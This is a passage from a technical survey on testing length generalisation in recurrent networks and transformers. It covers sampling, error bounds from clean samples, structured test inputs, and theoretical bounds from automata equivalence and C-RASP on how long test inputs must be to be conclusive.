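| *State Propagation Also Satisfies* | 16 | 64 | 4 | 5 |
| Santoni | 40 | 256 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Jung and colleagues | 10 | 80 | 8 | 3 |
| *PAR*, swaps | 32 | 512 | 16 | 6 |
| Fujii and Yamakita | 64 | 2,048 | 32 | 5 |

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tests inputs only up to twice the training length. That is enough to expose networks that fail just past the training length, as many did there, but passing such a test would be weak evidence that a network handles inputs of any length. Fujii and Yamakita tested longer inputs and found a failure that this limit would have missed. Without rotary encoding, their network was perfect in all five runs up to length 512, eight times the training length, and its accuracy declined only beyond that.

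*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) describes recurrent text models that were trained on 2,000-token inputs and could handle 128,000 tokens after 500 additional training steps. It proposes that recurrent models fail on long inputs because these produce internal states that never occurred in training. If so, a tester should also check whether the longest test inputs still produce new states, because if they do, even longer inputs may produce states that the tests didn't cover.

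### Sampling within each length

There are twice as many binary strings of length n + 1 as of length n. If a tester drew evenly from all binary strings of up to 500 symbols, 99.9% of the sample would have more than 490 symbols. Delétang and colleagues avoided this by drawing the length first. Fixing the number of inputs at each length in advance is safer still, since random draws give some lengths fewer inputs than others.

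For a yes-or-no task, the sample needs both strings that the network should accept and strings that it should reject. Random strings include plenty of both for parity, because each answer is right for half of all strings. But the language that contains only repetitions of 01, such as 010101, has just one string at each even length, so a network that rejected everything would get almost every random string right.

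There is in general no recipe for a finite set of negative examples that is good enough to train on, so Delétang and colleagues had their networks produce an output string instead of a yes or no. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that the theory Delétang and colleagues wanted to test is about machines that accept or reject strings. In Butoi and colleagues' own benchmark, FLaRe, networks must classify strings as inside or outside each of 18 languages. FLaRe has the same maximum training and test lengths as the earlier study.

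Butoi and colleagues label each example by tossing a fair coin, which keeps the two classes balanced. For a positive example, they draw a length from those at which the language has any strings, then draw a string of that length. If a finite automaton recognises the language, they generate the string by walking through the automaton's states. Choosing symbols blindly would often end the walk in a non-accepting state, so they first calculate the probability of each next move, given the current state and that the walk must accept after exactly the number of symbols remaining. They adapted an algorithm that calculates these probabilities for all lengths in one pass.

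One way to generate negative examples is to sample uniformly random strings half of the time and, the other half, to make a few random edits to a positive example by inserting, replacing or deleting single symbols. Each result is checked to confirm that it lies outside the language. The edited strings are important because a network can reject most random strings from superficial features. On the language of repeated 01s, for example, a transformer had the most trouble with strings only one or two edits away from a correct one.

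The cycle navigation task is another example. The input is a list of moves around a circle with five positions, followed by a digit for the final position, and the network must say whether the digit is right. All three architectures that Butoi and colleagues tested stopped at 93% accuracy because they made errors on inputs with the right format but the wrong digit. Random strings seldom have the right format, so a test with only random negatives would have produced few of these errors.

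The bracket strings in the experiments by El-Naggar and colleagues were all valid. As they point out, their test therefore cannot show whether a network would reject a string in which a closing bracket comes too early.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a network answers n random inputs correctly. If its true error rate on such inputs is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 inputs.

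In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen trace it to the one-sided exact confidence limit calculated above.

The bound holds only for the length and distribution of the inputs tested. A network that adds 10,000 random pairs of 100-bit numbers without a mistake could still have an error rate of 0.03% on such sums. Only about 0.002% of them have a carry that passes through 20 or more further columns, so the network could get all of those wrong.

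A test's bound on the error rate at a given length depends on the number of inputs at that length. FLaRe's test set has 5,010 strings, so a perfect score bounds the error rate across all lengths combined at 0.06%. But it has only about ten strings at each length, and ten correct answers out of ten give an exact bound of 26%. Fujii and Yamakita used 512 sequences at each length, which would give a bound of 0.6% if all were correct, and the 1,024 in *PAR* would give 0.3%.

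A tester who makes such a statement about many lengths at once needs a larger error bound at each length. For 20 lengths, a bound of about 6/n at each keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more. The inputs must also be independent and must not have been used to choose the network. If a researcher trains ten networks and reports the one that did best on the test set, a result with no errors is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

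### Adding structured inputs

The same formula works for a rare class of inputs if the tester samples from that class directly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes an addition test with at least 500 examples for each number of successive carries, because random sums almost never contain the longest runs of carries. If a network gets all 500 examples in one of these groups right, its error rate for sums of that kind is below 0.6%. A network that wrote its answers starting with the lowest digit stayed nearly perfect up to 20 successive carries, while one that wrote them in the usual order fell to 80% accuracy.

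The best source of ideas for structured inputs is how the correct algorithm works. A tester can identify what the algorithm has to remember, then design inputs that make the network store it for as long as possible or make its value as high as possible. For bracket counting, El-Naggar and colleagues built zigzag strings that alternate j opening brackets with j closing brackets until the string has 2,000 symbols. The length stays the same while j varies from 10 to 1,000, so any difference in the results must come from the depth of the count.

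These strings also helped to diagnose the faults. With j = 500, the count should return to zero at position 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before that, which indicates that each closing bracket lowered the count by slightly more than an opening bracket raised it. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets. Networks with ReLU units mostly failed at position 1,000, which suggests that each closing bracket lowered the count by too little.

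Extreme or repetitive inputs are also useful. Price and colleagues found that a network could multiply 2 by 2 correctly but get the product wrong when each number had 99 leading zeros. One of their networks failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way, although it was right on more than 99% of random 100-digit multiplications. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested small transformers on additions with the largest possible carry in every column, on strongly correlated numbers, and on sums close to a change in the number of digits. The networks remained mostly accurate, but they made more errors as the number of addends grew, especially on the additions with the largest carries and the sums close to a change in the number of digits.

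A designer's intuition about which inputs are hard can be wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports addition results for three checkpoints of a language model, grouped by carry pattern. Sums in which a carry passed through every digit were the easiest, with accuracies between 96.8% and 100%. The hardest sums looked as if they would produce a long carry but did not, and had accuracies between 65.6% and 73.8%. If the researchers had tested only long carries, they would have concluded that carrying was not a problem for the model. A structured test should also include near misses, which are inputs that resemble the case expected to be hard but have a different answer.

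### Searching for failures

At short lengths, the tester can try every possible input. The NCPU researchers measured accuracy on random inputs during training, and afterwards ran their four-bit adders on all 256 pairs of numbers. Eleven of the 13 adders were correct on every pair.

At greater lengths, the tester can search for failures using the number, such as a probability, that most networks compute before giving an answer. The tester starts from a random string, tries small changes, and keeps each one that moves this number towards the wrong answer. For the leaky parity network of the previous section, a suitable change is to flip two neighbouring symbols, because this alters the running parity at only one step. From any 693-symbol string with an odd number of 1s, 692 such trials lead to the only string of that length on which the network fails.

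Such a search can get stuck if no single change brings the output closer to the threshold, so it is worth repeating from several starting strings and with several kinds of change. Once the search finds a failure, the tester can shorten and vary the string to see which feature is responsible, then build a new class of structured inputs around that feature. A more systematic method, described in a later section, is to compare the network with an automaton extracted from it.

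A search that finds no failures does not give an error rate, because the tester did not draw the inputs at random. The 3/n rule applies only to the random part of the test.

### Repeating over training seeds

The failures of other runs are a good guide to what to look for, even when the claim is about one trained network. For example, someone who knew how the 1,121 decimal adders turned out would test long carries first.

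If the claim is about an architecture or a training method, the number of successful runs is part of the result. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each task, with different settings and seeds. Many of them worked well on 200-bit numbers, but usually only a few did on 2,000-bit numbers. Price and colleagues ran about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted how many runs achieved an error rate below 1%. For a medium-sized Neural GPU, 99% of runs did so on the training data and 53% on longer inputs. Most changes to the design raised the success rate by no more than ten percentage points, which is too small a gain to detect with a few runs.

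Three runs, a common number in recent papers, are weak evidence of reliability. The exact limit from the clean-sample calculation applies to runs as well as inputs. If all three runs succeed, the method could still fail up to 63% of the time, at the same 95% confidence level. With ten successes in ten runs, the limit is 26%.

It is better to report the result of every run than only the average or the best result. An average may not match the performance of any single run. On a task in which a ball moves under one of five cups, Fujii and Yamakita report a mean success rate of 73.62% for one model, but two of its three runs were perfect and the third always chose the middle cup. The best result can also mislead. On FLaRe's parity task, the best LSTM scored 100%, while the ten runs without longer validation strings averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

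Researchers also need to say how they chose the networks they report. Butoi and colleagues used two validation sets, one with strings of up to 40 symbols, as in training, and one with strings of up to 80. Selecting networks with the first set shows how an architecture performs when nothing in the process favours networks that handle longer strings. Selecting with the second is more likely to find a network that solves the task, if the architecture can solve it at all, but the selection has then already used lengths 41 to 80. Santoni also selected settings by accuracy on validation sequences longer than those in training, but computed the final scores on separate test sequences.

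### Reporting accuracy by length

Testers should report the accuracy at each length, because an average over all lengths can hide a breakdown at the longer ones. Santoni counts a task as solved if the average accuracy reaches 90%, the threshold Delétang and colleagues used, so a model that averaged 93.5% at tracking five objects counted as having solved that task. This threshold may be reasonable for comparing architectures, but meeting it doesn't show that a model is correct at every length. Delétang and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell slightly with length on some tasks they counted as successes, and suggested that small numerical errors were accumulating.

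A small decline in accuracy may be the only sign in a length test that a network could fail on longer inputs. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* reports parity results separately for each seed and length. One network with complex-valued states scored 100% at length 16, 99.9% at 32, 99.6% at 48 and 98.2% at 64, while another stayed at 100%. The mean at length 64 was 99.5%, which hides the first network's steady decline.

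The report should also state what counts as a correct answer. Delétang and colleagues measured the share of output symbols that were right, whereas Kaiser and Sutskever required the whole output to be right. The gap between these two scores grows with length. If a network gets each symbol right 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 37% of its 100-symbol outputs are free of errors. In the ball-swapping task, a small network placed 36.1% of the balls correctly after 20 to 40 swaps, but placed all five correctly in only 4.6% of examples. Guessing would place 20% of the balls correctly, so the network's 36.1% is only 16.1 percentage points above chance.

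For tasks with an answer at every step, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) distinguishes the average accuracy over all steps, the accuracy of the final state, and the share of sequences with no mistake at any step. A network can make mistakes along the way and still end in the right state, and it can score well on the average if its mistakes come late. The share of sequences with no mistake is the strictest measure, and usually the most informative for a claim that the network follows the algorithm. El-Naggar and colleagues added the position of the first mistake, which can still distinguish between networks that all fail on the full sequence.

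The chance level also has to be calculated carefully. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, which split into two sets of 60, and each swap of two neighbours moves the order from one set to the other. After a known number of swaps, only 60 orders are possible, so Fujii and Yamakita compared their networks with a guessing rate of 1 in 60.

An accuracy reported as 100.00% may be the result of rounding. A single error disproves a universal claim, so raw counts, such as "0 errors in 512 sequences", are better than percentages. When there are errors, an interval shows how precise the estimate is. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) plots accuracy at each length with 95% intervals, based on up to 100 problems per length. Results on structured inputs belong in separate rows, because errors on a few hundred sums with long carries would barely change an average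 over many thousands of random sums. The failing inputs are also worth publishing, since other researchers can run them on their own networks with little effort.

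## When a finite test is conclusive

A finite test can prove that a network handles inputs of any length if the tester already knows that the network behaves like a machine of limited size. A machine that computes parity correctly up to length 100 and then reverses its answers needs 203 states, almost all of them to keep track of the length. The number of states limits how long the shortest input that produces a mistake can be, and for finite automata this limit is easy to calculate.

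### Agreement up to length m + n − 2

If two automata with m and n states give the same answer on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols, they give the same answer on strings of any length. The argument goes back to Edward Moore's work in the 1950s.

Put the states of both automata into one list of m + n states. For each number k, sort the list into groups, so that two states share a group if a run from either of them gives the same answers on all strings of up to k symbols. At k = 0 the only string is the empty one, so there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. (If every state accepts, or every state rejects, the automata already agree on everything.)

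Raising k can split groups but cannot merge them. Two states share a group at k + 1 exactly when they agree on the empty string and every symbol takes them to states that share a group at k. The groups at k therefore determine the groups at k + 1, so if one step splits no group, no later step does either. The number of groups starts at two and cannot exceed m + n, so at most m + n − 2 steps can split a group. If the two start states share a group at k = m + n − 2, they share one for every k, and the automata are equivalent.

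In general the bound cannot be lowered. For example, a one-state automaton can accept every input, while an n-state automaton can count symbols and reject once it has read n − 1 of them. Their outputs first differ at length n − 1, which equals the bound, 1 + n − 2.

For parity m is 2, so the bound is n. If a tester knew that a network behaved like an automaton with at most 50 states, a perfect score on all strings of up to 50 symbols would prove that the network computes parity at every length. Testing all of these strings, about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, would take 26 days at a billion strings per second. Chen and colleagues state the corresponding result for learning, which is that the answers on all strings up to length 2c − 2 identify any automaton with at most c states. For example, the seven strings of up to two symbols are enough to identify a two-state automaton over two symbols.

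### The W-method

Most of those tests are unnecessary if the target has many states and the tested machine can have only a few more. Software engineers, who often specify a program's behaviour as a finite automaton, can use a smaller set of tests that M. P. Vasilevskii described in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978. It has three ingredients:

- P is a set of strings that contains, for each state of the target automaton, one string that leads to it. For parity, the empty string and 1 are enough.
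- W is a set of strings that tells the target's states apart: for any two states, at least one string in W gets different answers from them. It includes the empty string, which is all that parity needs, because one state accepts and the other rejects.
- k is the number of states that the tested machine may have beyond the m states of the target. The tester has to assume this number.

Each test is a string from P, followed by any string of up to k + 1 symbols, followed by a string from W. A machine that passes all the tests and has at most m + k states is equivalent to the target.

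To see why, the strings in P lead the machine to m different states, since the answers on W differ after each of them. At most k states remain. Allowing one more symbol after the strings in P reaches at least one new state until none are left, so strings from P followed by up to k symbols reach every state. Each state of the machine can then be labeled with the target state that gives the same answers on W. There is exactly one such target state, because the target's states all give different answers on W. The tests with one further symbol confirm that the machine's transitions between labels match the target's transitions between states. The label of the machine's current state therefore matches the target's current state after a string of any length.

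For parity, the number of tests grows as follows:

| States the network may have | W-method tests | All strings up to the m + n − 2 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,535 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1,572,863 | 2,097,151 |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Each extra state the tester allows for doubles the number of tests, or multiplies it by s for an alphabet of s symbols. No better choice of tests can avoid this growth. An earlier section described a rival that computes parity on every string except one and has three more states than that string has symbols. If the tester allows for k extra states, there is such a rival for every string of k − 1 symbols, and only a test on that string can distinguish it from parity. A conclusive set of tests must therefore include all 2ᵏ⁻¹ of these strings.

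The W-method saves many more tests when the target is large. If the specification were a 203-state automaton over two symbols, about 123,000 tests would be enough, provided the tester could assume that the program had no extra states. The number of strings up to the general length bound, which is 404 here, has 122 digits.

### Why the bound rarely helps with a network

A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton, so testing up to some finite length is always conclusive. But a state of fifty 32-bit numbers has 1,600 bits, so the network can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states (more than 10⁴⁸¹). Proving by testing that such a network computes parity would require strings of up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

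Testing every string up to the bound is infeasible even for the leaky parity network, whose state is a single number. About 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is about that length, although the network first fails at length 693. A computer could process one string that long, but not all of them. It could also go through the billion states and check which state each symbol leads to, but that would be a proof from the network's internal workings, which a later section covers.

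A network with 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states may still behave exactly like an automaton with two. The bound depends on the number of states that differ in their future answers, so a short test would be conclusive if the tester knew that this number was small. Test results alone cannot show that it is small, because a different automaton with more states passes the same tests. In software testing, the engineer can use the program's design to set k, but for a trained network there is usually no comparable basis for choosing a small number.

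### Length complexity

Chen and colleagues define the length complexity of a collection of machines as the smallest n such that any two machines in it that are not equivalent differ on some string of at most n symbols. For the collection of all machines up to a given size c, two machines that agree on every string up to this length must therefore agree on all strings. Size can be the number of states, the program length or any other measure, as long as there are only finitely many machines of each size.

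Length complexity is then always finite. There are finitely many pairs of machines up to size c, each pair that differs has a shortest distinguishing string, and the longest of these strings determines the value. But a tester needs to know an upper bound on this value to know when to stop. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute an upper bound for every c exactly when equivalence is decidable, which means that some algorithm can take any two of the machines and correctly determine whether they agree on every input.

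If we can compute the length complexity, we can decide whether two machines are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. They are equivalent if they never differ. Conversely, if we have an algorithm for equivalence, we can use it to compute the length complexity. We list all the machines up to size c and use the algorithm to find the pairs that differ. For each of those pairs, we try strings in order of length until one distinguishes the machines. The search must end because a distinguishing string exists, and the greatest length it reaches over all the pairs is the length complexity. Both arguments assume that every machine eventually gives an answer on every input.

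Equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, and even for a restricted type called linear grammars. So by the theorem, their length complexity is finite at every size but grows faster than any function that an algorithm can compute.

A cautious learner, one that must be right whenever it answers, can never safely answer on the class of all finite automata. Given an upper limit on the number of states in the target, it can compute the input length at which only one candidate remains. Chen and colleagues show that a cautious learner can succeed on exactly the classes whose length complexity has a computable bound.

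### Counting programs and Diophantine equations

Whether a computable bound exists for transformers depends on how they round numbers. Theorists study this with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position in the string, a C-RASP program can count the positions so far that have some property, add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine the outcomes with "and", "or" and "not". The program's answer is the outcome at the last position. For example, to check whether brackets balance, a program marks every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the string if the count of marked positions is zero and the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. This program has depth two because it counts positions that it identified by counting.

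C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the precision grows slowly with the length of the input. The extra precision lets an attention head average over every position in a long string. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, even if the program has depth two.

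The proof turns equations into programs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation whose solutions must be whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions. Any such equation can be broken into steps of three forms: x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Yang and colleagues represent each variable's value by the number of times a letter occurs in the string. A program can check the first two forms by comparing counts.

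Multiplication takes more work, because a program can add counts but not multiply them. The solution is to require a repetitive string. For 2 · 3 = 6 it is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's; the spaces are only for readability, and the capital letters are for bookkeeping. Counts run from the beginning of the string, so a program cannot directly measure the length of one block of z's. But it can require that, at every y, the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and that, at every Y, there are as many z's as Z's. Together with rules about the order of the letters, this forces every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's.

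To encode a whole equation, the program requires one segment of this kind for each step, separated by markers, and checks that each variable has the same count in every segment that uses it. The program accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. If the length complexity of C-RASP had a computable bound, one could decide which equations have solutions by comparing each of these programs with the program that rejects everything, on strings up to that length. No algorithm can decide this, so there is no computable bound for two-layer C-RASP or for the corresponding transformers.

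In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues use the equation x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴, whose smallest solution in positive whole numbers has w = 422,481. A program could encode this equation by multiplying out the fourth powers, and require all four numbers to be positive. Any string it accepts must then contain at least 422,481⁴ copies of one letter, which is more than 3 × 10²². On all shorter strings, it gives the same answers as a program that rejects everything.

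The theorem rules out a general procedure for all such programs, but it does not rule out proving a particular network correct. The theorem also depends on which programs the class contains. Chen and colleagues had earlier found computable bounds for one-layer C-RASP and for some two-layer programs. Their result is consistent with the theorem because their two-layer programs cannot include added constants, as in the condition that the number of a's minus the number of b's is at most 4. The encoding of equations relies on such conditions, and Yang and colleagues prove that programs without them cannot recognise balanced brackets with a limited depth of nesting.

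### Rounding inside attention

If a transformer also rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention, it can count occurrences only up to a threshold set by its precision, so it can no longer compare two counts of unlimited size. Yang and colleagues show that a computable bound then exists and is exponential in the size of the transformer.

The proof first translates the transformer into a formula that can refer to earlier symbols only through the phrase "at some earlier position". For example, the condition "at least three a's so far" becomes "there is an a, before it another a, and before that another". A threshold that takes p bits to write down can be as large as 2ᵖ, so the formula can be exponentially longer than the description of the transformer. Logicians had already proved that if any string satisfies a formula of this type, then so does one whose length is at most polynomial in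 the length of the formula. To compare two transformers, one applies this result to a formula that is true exactly when their answers differ.

A conclusive test sometimes needs inputs whose length is exponential in the network's precision. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. On inputs shorter than 2ᵖ symbols, it gives the same answers as a network that rejects everything. That length is 256 symbols for 8 bits, 65,536 for 16 bits and about 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

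The table shows how the length depends on what the tester knows about both machines.

| What the tester knows about both machines | Length at which agreement implies equivalence |
|---|---|
| Finite automata with at most c states | 2c − 2 |
| One-layer C-RASP, constants no larger than T | at most proportional to T² |
| Two-layer C-RASP without added constants, K counts in the first layer | at most T to a power proportional to K |
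| Two-layer C-RASP of limited program length | no computable bound |
| Transformers that round everywhere, with limited bits, width and layers | exponential in these limits |

Yang and colleagues suggest that these results may help explain why trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs, since a learner may need impractically long strings to identify the right solution. That is possible, but the bounds are for the two machines in a class that are hardest to tell apart. The target "more a's than b's", for example, has a one-layer program with tiny constants, and a tester who could assume that the network was equally simple would need to test it only on short strings.

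### The bound for one small transformer

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a bound with explicit constants, so we can calculate a test length C for a particular transformer. They consider transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set of values, have no positional encodings, let each attention head attend only to earlier positions, and produce an output at every position. If two such transformers use the same set of values and agree on every string up to length C, they agree on every string.

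The proof uses an automaton that reads a string and tracks whether the two transformers have disagreed yet. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, because attention can only detect facts about the past of the form "this has occurred at least so many times", and such a fact stays true once it is true. In a shortest string that leads to a disagreement, every symbol must move the automaton to a new state, since a symbol that didn't could be removed. The string's length is therefore at most the greatest number of times the automaton can change state, and C is an upper limit on that number.

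Henry and colleagues derive two values for C and use the smaller. One depends on the width of the transformers and is usually enormous. The other is the binomial coefficient

C₁ = (rL + s choose s)

where L is the number of layers in the deeper transformer, s is the size of the alphabet, and r is the number of equal positive terms that is certain to make a sum inside attention overflow to infinity.

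For example, suppose a one-layer transformer over the alphabet {0, 1} uses roughly 8-bit arithmetic, in which every number is a multiple of 1/16 between −127/16 and 127/16, or plus or minus infinity. Adding 128 copies of the smallest positive value, 1/16, gives 8, which overflows, so r is 128. Then C₁ = (130 choose 2) = 130 × 129 / 2 = 8,385. With a width of 16 and a single attention head, the other formula gives about 4 × 10⁴⁴, so C is the smaller value, 8,385. Adding a second layer would raise C to 33,153, and using a four-letter alphabet with one layer would raise it to about 12 million.

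A computer can easily process a string of 8,385 symbols, unlike the 2¹⁶⁰⁰-symbol strings needed for the recurrent network. But testing every string up to 8,385 symbols long is still impossible, because the number of such strings has 2,525 digits.

The lemma applies only if a transformer of the same kind can compute the target, so it does not apply to parity. An automaton for parity goes back and forth between two states, but these transformers can never return to an earlier state. On a string of only ones, the small transformer above can change state at most 128 times, after which its output stays the same. It must therefore give a wrong answer on a string of either 129 or 130 ones. Once the arithmetic is fixed, those two strings are enough to refute any claim that such a network computes parity.

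Any correct bound on the input length that needs testing must depend on the model's numerical precision. Henry and colleagues construct two transformers, one of which outputs 1 from the second position onwards. The other does the same until an attention sum has more than k terms, when the sum overflows and the output changes to 0. The two agree on every string of up to k + 1 symbols and disagree on every longer one.

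### Trading the number of strings against their length

Since nobody can test every string up to length C, Henry and colleagues also ask what a random sample is worth. They consider a learner that returns some transformer that is correct on N random training strings, drawn evenly from all strings of up to K symbols. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of that transformer on random strings up to any greater length is at most

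s/(s − 1) × (B ln |F| + 3 ln(2/δ)) / (N × a(K))

Here B is the number of weights, |F| is the number of values each weight can take, and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s.

The last factor connects length to sample size. As long as the automaton that tracks disagreements can still move, at least one of the s symbols moves it, so a random symbol moves it with probability at least 1/s. After C moves, it can't change any further, and the transformers have either disagreed already or never will. So at least a share a(K) of the disagreements that would ever occur on an endless random string appears within the first K symbols.

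Suppose the small transformer has width 16, one attention head and one output number. By Henry and colleagues' count, it has 1,361 weights, each with 257 possible values. At K = 16,770, which is twice C, a(K) is at least one half. With δ = 5%, the error rate is then at most about 30,250/N, so about 3 million training strings would guarantee an error rate below 1% at every greater length. At K = 8,385, a(K) is 2⁻⁸³⁸⁵, which makes the guarantee worthless, and at smaller values of K there is no guarantee.

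Testing a finished network takes far fewer strings, because the number of weights matters only when the same data was used to choose the network. If the network is right at every position of n new random strings of exactly K symbols, then by the rule from the previous section, its error rate at that length is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Dividing this limit by a(K) gives a limit for every length. If the small transformer made no mistakes on 10,000 such strings of 16,770 symbols, its error rate on random strings of any length would be below 0.06%, with the same confidence.

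This result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the leaky parity network shows. The network is almost perfect on random strings of 2,000 symbols but no better than guessing at 10,000. It can fail this late because its state keeps moving back and forth, and no fixed number of moves is enough to show whether it will ever make a mistake. Even for the small transformer, the guarantee covers only random strings.

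With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the constants are enormous. Causing an overflow would take about 2²⁷⁷ additions of the smallest positive 32-bit value, which puts C₁ near 2⁵⁵³ for one layer and two symbols. The assumption about overflow may also fail on real hardware, where a running sum can stop growing long before it overflows, as the counter that stops at 16,777,216 does. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that 32-bit arithmetic may not meet their assumptions exactly, and they present their theory as predicting how the requirements grow rather than specific lengths.

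Positional information weakens the guarantee further. Henry and colleagues extend it to attention heads that see only a window of the last few positions, but the automaton may then need a particular run of several symbols to move to a new state. The probability of such a run occurring falls exponentially with the size of the window and the number of layers. They do not cover the positional encodings that most language models use.

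To test whether the predicted trade-off appears in practice, they trained ordinary 32-bit transformers on three families of tasks: detecting whether a string has at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have occurred, and listing which letters have previously followed the current one. They ran ten seeds for each setting and kept only the networks that were perfect on their training data. In the main comparison, they tested these networks on strings five times as long as the training strings and counted a string as correct only if every output was right.

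In all three families, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed. For a fixed total number of training symbols, fewer, longer strings usually gave the best results. The task of detecting whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet shows why. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about 3 times in a million, so a training set of such strings would almost never include a positive example. About 80% of random 62-letter strings contain all 15 letters.

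Larger values of k generally required more and longer training strings, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained network had no consistent effect, although the theoretical bounds grow with network size. These experiments support the general trade-off, but they do not test the guarantee. The trained networks included layer normalisation, which the theory leaves out. Because runs were selected for perfect training accuracy, some of the reported results may rest on a single run out of ten.

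## Whether training makes the general algorithm likely

A finite test is conclusive only if the tester already knows that the network behaves like a small machine. Without that knowledge, a passed test might still be good evidence that the network handles inputs of any length, provided that training tends to produce simple solutions. Machines that match the target up to length N and fail later are usually more complicated than the target, so such training should seldom produce one.

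### The simplest hypothesis that fits

Gold's theorem supports this argument in an ideal case. Gold's learner returns the first candidate on its list that fits the data. If the list runs from simple to complex, the learner chooses the simplest hypothesis that fits, and Chen and colleagues call this learner the Minimum-Complexity Interpolator. It eventually returns a correct candidate, because only finitely many candidates come before the right one, and each of them either computes the same function or gives a wrong answer on some string. Once the data include such a string for each wrong candidate, the learner has discarded them all, and no later data can make it discard the right one.

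For parity, with finite automata listed by number of states, this happens at length 2. The 203-state rival comes so late in the list that the learner never reaches it. If training worked like this learner, we could tell from the training data alone that the network computes parity, and a length test would only check that training does work this way.

A less strict version of the argument replaces the rule with a probability, assigned before any test, that halves with each extra bit of a program's length. A parity program that reverses its answers after length N has to contain the number N, and a standard code for whole numbers uses 2d + 1 bits for a number with d binary digits. Together, all the rivals with N of at least 128 are then at most 1/512 as probable as parity, even if the rest of their extra code adds no bits. So if these were the only rivals, a perfect score up to length 128 would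 leave odds of at least 512 to 1 in favour of parity, and each doubling of the tested length would double those odds.

This prior also gives exact correctness a positive probability, which the earlier priors over the leaky network's weight did not. But the result depends on how we measure simplicity. The rival has a hundred times as many states as the parity machine, but as a program it may be only a few dozen bits longer. The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function (reviewed in Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*). Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, but the constant can easily exceed a few dozen bits. The argument therefore needs evidence about which kind of simplicity, if any, training favours.

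### Short programs for transformers

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure designed for transformers that builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's variant, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would probably struggle to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but cannot divide a position number by two.

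Their RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, the task must have a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs. The conjecture is based on a rough model in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This model is equivalent to Gold's learner with the list ordered by program length.

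In the experiments, transformers generalised well on four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Models trained to count with sequences of 60 or more symbols were almost perfect up to length 150, the longest tested. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, which fits the condition about varied data. Addition and parity have no simple RASP-L program in their usual form, and on these tasks the models did no better than chance when inputs were five or more symbols longer than those in training.

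The researchers also used the conjecture to predict the effect of changing a task, which is a stronger test than explaining known results. They had the model write down the running parity after each 1 and label every position in the string, because a short program exists for this version. With training strings longer than about 35 symbols, most of the 20 runs at each training length were perfect on strings of 50 symbols.

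But the conjecture is weaker than the universal claim. Zhou and colleagues do not expect perfect accuracy at arbitrary lengths, and did not observe it. They attribute this to noisy optimisation, continuous weights and finite precision, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) adds that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists. A small transformer might find one by chance, but a large one with random initial weights probably mixes many computations until one of them begins to reduce the loss.

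### A theorem about an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, the counting language described earlier. In the paper's version of C-RASP, programs can also use positions in limited ways, such as checking whether a position is even or which symbol comes immediately before it.

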